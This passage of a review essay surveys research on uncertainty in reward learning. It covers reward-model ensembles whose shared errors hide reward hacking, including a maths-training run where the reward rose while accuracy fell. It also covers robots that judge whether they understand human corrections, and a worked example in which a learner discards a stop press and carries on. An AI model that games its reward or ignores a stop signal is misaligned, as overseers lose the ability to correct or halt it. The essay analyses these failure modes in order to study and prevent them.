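The lists are the clearest error, since the people who made the comparisons showed no preference for them. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for answers unlike anything in the training data. Optimisation pushes the language model towards such answers, and all the ensemble's members can extrapolate from the data in the same wrong way.

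Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this. Suppose an ensemble has J members, the errors of each have variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two members is ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

For five members and σ² = 1, this gives:

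| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

As members' errors become more alike, the ensemble's average prediction becomes less accurate and its members disagree less. An ensemble whose members agree closely may therefore be very accurate or very wrong. Adding members barely helps when their errors are highly correlated, since 100 members with an error correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.25 independent ones.

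Errors that the ensemble's members share do more harm when the best answer is chosen from a larger set. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the best of K answers is at most √(2v × ln K), leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to a question. If the errors follow a bell curve, v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score. With v = 0.84, this limit is about 2 for the best of 10 answers and about 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Disagreement among the members need not rise with the overrating, because it doesn't measure the errors they share.

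They also prove that nobody can find the shared part of the error from the scores alone. If every member gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and every member has overrated it by 5. A learner that relies on disagreement would be equally confident in both cases because the scores are identical. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour, where the same choices fit very different values.

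### What newer experiments add

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that even very similar reward models, ten scoring heads on one shared language model, disagreed about the same answers in tests of chat, safety and reasoning. The paper treats this as meaningful variation in what the heads had learned, rather than noise. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the heads disagree where they are wrong. Each head also has only 2,048 trainable parameters, and if the shared model doesn't represent something people care about, none of the heads can take it into account. The ensemble is then in much the same position as Milli and colleagues' robot with a missing feature.

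A better test is whether a reward model's estimated uncertainty is higher when the model is wrong. A 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found only a weak relation between estimated uncertainty and actual error. It also found that using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect next worked no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues mention that this may be because the ensemble's members shared a starting model.

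*RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a systematic way to measure this and applies it to the most common methods. Each reward model gives an answer a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. If the ranges for two answers don't overlap, the model's prediction of which one people prefer counts as confident. The important figure is how often confident predictions are wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model's confidence helps identify its errors. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 comparisons right and are confident about 65. The first is wrong in 5 of its 65 confident predictions (8%) and 15 of the other 35 (43%), so low confidence is a useful sign that a prediction may be wrong. The second is wrong in 13 of its 65 confident predictions and 7 of the other 35, which is 20% in both groups, so its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

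*RewardUQ* finds that model size and starting point affect the results most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and the paper suggests that much of it would have done better with models already tuned for scoring answers. Some disappointing results may therefore reflect poor design choices rather than a basic limit. However, these measures compare predictions with people's recorded preferences, so a reward model that confidently reproduces misleading preferences still gets a good score.

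Using more varied models has not solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school maths problems without giving it the right answers. Four models from different families judged each solution, and the reward was the average of their judgments. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

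This is worrying because the models came from different developers and should share fewer errors than copies that differ only in their random seeds. But one of the four judges was the model in training. The reward was also a plain average, and a rule that penalised disagreement might have done better. The experiment shows that using different models was not enough to make averaging work, but it leaves open whether the judges' disagreement would have given a warning.

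*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for averaging. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, improvements on one carry over to the other, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. But averaging can bring an ensemble closer to the true reward only if its members' errors at least partly cancel out. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, adding members does not remove the errors they share.

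### When the comparisons themselves mislead

Some shared errors come from the people who make the comparisons. Standard reward models assume that people judge what they see, or that they judge each action by what a perfect agent could achieve afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's judgements also depend on how capable they believe the AI system is. In an experiment, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

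One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the cliff road is worth +10 if the car stays on it and −10 if it doesn't, and the safe road is worth 0. A woman who thinks the car will fail 10% of the time values the cliff road at 8 and prefers it. If the trained car actually fails 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −2. She wants to arrive safely, and prefers the worse road only because she is wrong about how often the car fails.

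Every reward model in an ensemble trained on her comparisons will learn that the cliff road is better. The models won't disagree, because the data are clear. Asking more people won't help if they all overestimate the car.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers look for methods that account for how far an answer is from the training data. Such a method might have flagged the assistant that wrote half its answers as lists, even though the ensemble scored them highly. It would not flag the cliff road, because that road is in the training data. It would also flag good answers that are unusual.

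Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding errors shared by all members of an ensemble requires outside evidence of quality. A single outside judge isn't enough, because noise in its scores looks exactly like a shared error. They show that two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, and they recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate model. School maths has an exact checker, which let researchers see accuracy falling while the reward rose. Outside evidence about what people want has to come from people, and the learner needs a human model to interpret it.

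## Experiments with people: robots that judge whether they understand a correction

When someone pushes a robot arm off its path, they are objecting to what it is doing, and researchers can choose what the person objects to. They can ask people to correct a fault that the robot cannot represent, then see what the robot learns from the correction. Bobu and colleagues ran such experiments with their confidence check, which builds on a method some of them had helped develop to predict where pedestrians will walk.

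### Doubting a prediction

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone that has to avoid a woman walking across a room. The drone's model treats her as noisily rational and heading for a known goal. If she steps around a coffee spill that isn't in the model, she looks irrational, although the fault is in the model. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat the rationality parameter β as a measure of how well the model fits her (higher β means a better fit), and the drone updates its estimate of β after every step.

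Suppose β is either 10 or 0.05, with equal probability, and she can step straight ahead or to either side. In the model, a sideways step is worth 1 less than a straight one. With β = 10, she would step to a given side about once in 22,000 steps, and with β = 0.05, about once in three. Five straight steps raise the probability that β is 10 to 99.5%, and one sideways step then lowers it to about 3%.

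But after ten straight steps, the same sideways step would leave the drone 85% sure of the high β. Routine evidence gradually reduces the doubt, as it did with the catch-all hypothesis. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the drone's belief about β back towards even odds between observations. If it moved a tenth of the way back each time, the drone would never be more than about 93% sure before a step, and one sideways step would always make it doubt its model.

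A drone with a low β makes vaguer predictions and so keeps further away from her. To test this, the researchers recorded 16 people walking a total of 48 paths and replayed the recordings to a simulated drone. They compared a drone that estimated β with two whose β stayed at 10 or 0.05:

- **The model was right.** All three drones did about equally well.
- **The walkers avoided a spill the drone didn't know about.** The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the walkers. It also reached its goal faster.
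- **The walkers headed for a goal the drone didn't know about.** All three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

The results suggest that a robot can keep some doubt about its model of the human without becoming too cautious to be useful. They don't test deference, because the experiment used a recording, so no one could object to what the drone did.

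### Doubting every objective at once

Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to what a person wants. Their robot arm carries a cup and knows about three features: how efficiently it moves, how close the cup is to the table, and how close it is to a laptop. An objective, θ, is a set of weights on these features. The robot considers 19 objectives and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, where a higher β again means a better fit. It updates its belief about both together:

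P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The input can be a path along which someone guides the arm. The human model is the noisily rational one, with many options instead of two and costs instead of values:

P(input | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the input under θ) / (sum of the same expression over all possible inputs)

The weights of every objective have the same overall size, since rescaling them could otherwise cancel out a change in β.

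For a simplified example, suppose the robot considers only two objectives, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop, and β is either 5 or 0. A woman can guide the arm along one of three paths. One stays close to the table, one avoids the laptop, and one does neither but keeps the cup away from her body. A path costs 0 if it meets the objective and 1 if it doesn't. If all four combinations start out equally likely, the robot's beliefs after one demonstration are:

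| Objective and β | She keeps the cup close to the table | She keeps the cup away from her body |
|---|---|---|
| Table, β = 5 | 59% | 1% |
| Laptop, β = 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| Table, β = 0 | 20% | 49% |
| Laptop, β = 0 | 20% | 49% |

The path close to the table fits one objective well, so that objective gets a high β. The path that protects her body fits neither, so β is probably 0 whichever objective is right. Over several attempts, a clumsy person who cared about the table would still tend to favour the table objective. If no objective gets a high β, she may well care about something that isn't on the list.

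### When the confidence was misleading

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The researchers told the participants what to care about, so the researchers knew whether it was on the robot's list.

When participants protected the laptop, which was on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they protected their own bodies, which was not on the list, its confidence was low for every objective. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

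The method failed when participants started from a different position and demonstrated how to protect their bodies. Some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. A robot that acted on this inference could carry coffee close to someone's body once the laptop was moved. Its high confidence would not reveal the error, because the wrong objective explained the demonstrations well.

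Other participants took a short path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for their demonstrations. Its overall confidence therefore stayed low when the researchers combined all the demonstrations. This is only partly reassuring, since it depended on people taking different routes. If everyone had avoided the laptop, more demonstrations would have made the robot more confident in its mistake.

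The robot could also be unsure even when the right feature was on its list. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path. By that measure, the best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could not clearly infer the objective from a single demonstration, although all 12 together pointed to the right one.

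Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when confidence is low, their method can't tell whether the robot's list of features lacks what the person wants or its model of the person is wrong. This matters because a designer would fix the first problem by adding a feature and the second by changing how the robot interprets behaviour.

### Learning from a push

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues instead compare her push with the smallest push that would have changed the features on the robot's list by the same amount:

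β = k / (2λ × (effort of her push − effort of the smallest push))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is how much she is assumed to dislike effort. With λ = 1, a push that wastes 1 unit of effort gives a β of 3.5, and one that wastes 7 units gives 0.5. If the robot knows only about height, little of her effort looks wasted when she pushes the cup straight down, but most of it looks wasted when she tilts the cup upright.

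The researchers tested this on single pushes from 12 more people, calculating β with different features on the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the list included what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), but it varied widely among these pushes because some people pushed less efficiently than others. The pushes that the robot couldn't explain still changed features on its list, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody had meant to teach it.

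Bobu and colleagues used these pushes to estimate how likely each value of β is when the robot's list can explain a push and when it can't. The robot then learns by the rule

new weights = old weights − α × w × change in features

where α sets the speed of learning and w is roughly the probability that the list can explain the push. Ordinary learning sets w to 1. If ordinary learning would change a weight by 0.5 and w is 0.1, the weight changes by only 0.05.

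In a user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person tried both ordinary learning and the new rule, on tasks where the robot knew about the relevant feature and tasks where it didn't. The researchers measured regret, meaning how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the path people were trying to teach:

| | The robot knew the feature | The robot did not know the feature |
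|---|---|---|
| Regret with the new rule | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better. This makes sense, because a robot that has no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright. The new rule only stopped it from making the height worse when people pushed it to correct the angle.

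The study is good evidence that doubt can prevent one kind of mistake. However, the researchers showed participants the path they should teach, and the tasks involved only a few features, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work for people with their own preferences.

### Ignoring, asking and obeying

When the robot in the user study doubted that it understood a correction, it learned less from the correction instead of deferring to it. Responding this way can make a learner with second-order uncertainty harder to stop. For example, a learner might assign a 90% probability to its plan being worth +10 rather than −10, and assume that people err 5% of the time. If someone presses stop, the probability that the plan is good falls to 32%, and the learner stops. If the learner instead discards the press because it decides it doesn't understand it, the probability stays at 90%, and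 the learner carries on.

Bobu and colleagues do suggest discarding corrections that a robot can't explain in some assistive tasks, where it works close to a person. For tasks that the person and robot do together, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification. The same signal, a low β under every objective, can trigger either response, so designers have to choose. Suppose that asking costs 0.5 and gets a correct answer that the robot understands:

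| Response to the press | If the plan is harmful | If the press was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | −10 | +10 |
| Obey it | 0 | 0 |
| Pause and ask | −0.5 | +9.5 |

Asking is best if the probability of harm is between 5% and 95%, but the learner may get that probability wrong. If it is 99% sure that its plan is good and discards the press, it will calculate that asking isn't worthwhile. Designers would therefore need to make it ask whenever its confidence is low, whatever it expects to gain.

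Other robots respond to doubt by giving people more control. The robot simulated by Milli and colleagues keeps obeying if it can't explain the orders it receives. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) study robots that work out what someone is trying to do and help her do it. If she wants something the robot doesn't know about, its help gets in her way. Their robot detects when this happens, gives control back to her, and learns the new task by watching.

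In a user study, this robot performed well on tasks it knew and better than earlier methods on tasks it didn't know. This is much closer to what supporters of second-order uncertainty want, because the robot stops interfering when it is uncertain. But a robot that confuses protecting a body with protecting a laptop would not be uncertain, so it would keep control.

### Teaching the robot what it is missing

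Asking for clarification helps only if the robot can use the answer. If its list of features doesn't include distance from a person's body, it can't interpret a second demonstration any better than the first. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) therefore has the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature. She guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from her body, for example, she could start with the cup beside her and move it steadily away.

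The method assumes that the person knows what she was trying to correct, which seems reasonable when her own correction prompted the request. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) tested the method with people and a simulated arm. It reports that learning the missing feature produced rewards that worked better in new situations than those of a neural network trained directly on the raw data.

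The feature can also be on the robot's list but poorly taught. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and doesn't keep a consistent distance from a laptop. Her demonstrations don't show whether she is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

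In a study of 12 people, the researchers compared naming the feature with asking for more demonstrations without guidance, and with first showing people what the robot had learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, naming the feature raised the quality of the robot's behaviour by 0.021, while the other two methods lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. These changes are small, and the improvement depended on the robot assuming that people had focused on the feature it named. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption to all three methods, the differences were no longer significant.

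Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by giving the robot a better model of the person. Because the robot has told people which feature to focus on, it has a reason to interpret their demonstrations as being about that feature. People also tended to follow the instruction, whereas those who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two paths a person prefers. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features and discards the rest, so its questions focus on the poorly taught ones. In another study of 12 people, both this reset and naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together.

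The researchers told the robot which feature was poorly taught. In simulations where it had to work this out itself, it sometimes discarded accurate information about a feature and performed worse at first. The robot also assumes that people consider only the feature it names. If it asks a woman about distance from her body and she rejects a path because it passes too close to her cat, the robot will wrongly attribute the rejection to the path's distance from her body.

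Spoken corrections can reveal a feature that isn't on the list, which these questions still can't do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to interpret such corrections. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model judges whether the robot's features explain the complaint. If they don't, it adds distance from the laptop as a feature. It can then broaden this feature to cover all electronics, and remove features it judges irrelevant.

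The paper reports that its method did better than methods that can make fewer kinds of edit. One earlier method, which can only add features, scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing feature.

This gives the robot a way to determine when it needs a new hypothesis, which Wenmackers and Romeijn left outside their theory. But the robot depends on the language model's judgement. If the model wrongly classifies the list as complete, the robot won't add the missing feature, and if the model removes a feature that matters, it creates a new gap.

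Language models can't yet replace the person either, at least for some corrections. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), one sentence from a person could get a robot to pick up objects it had been missing. A model that watched the same video and had to give the same kind of correction didn't help. Unlike the model, the person had judged when the robot missed and by how far. But the robot didn't learn anything lasting from the person's correction, so each new task needed another sentence.
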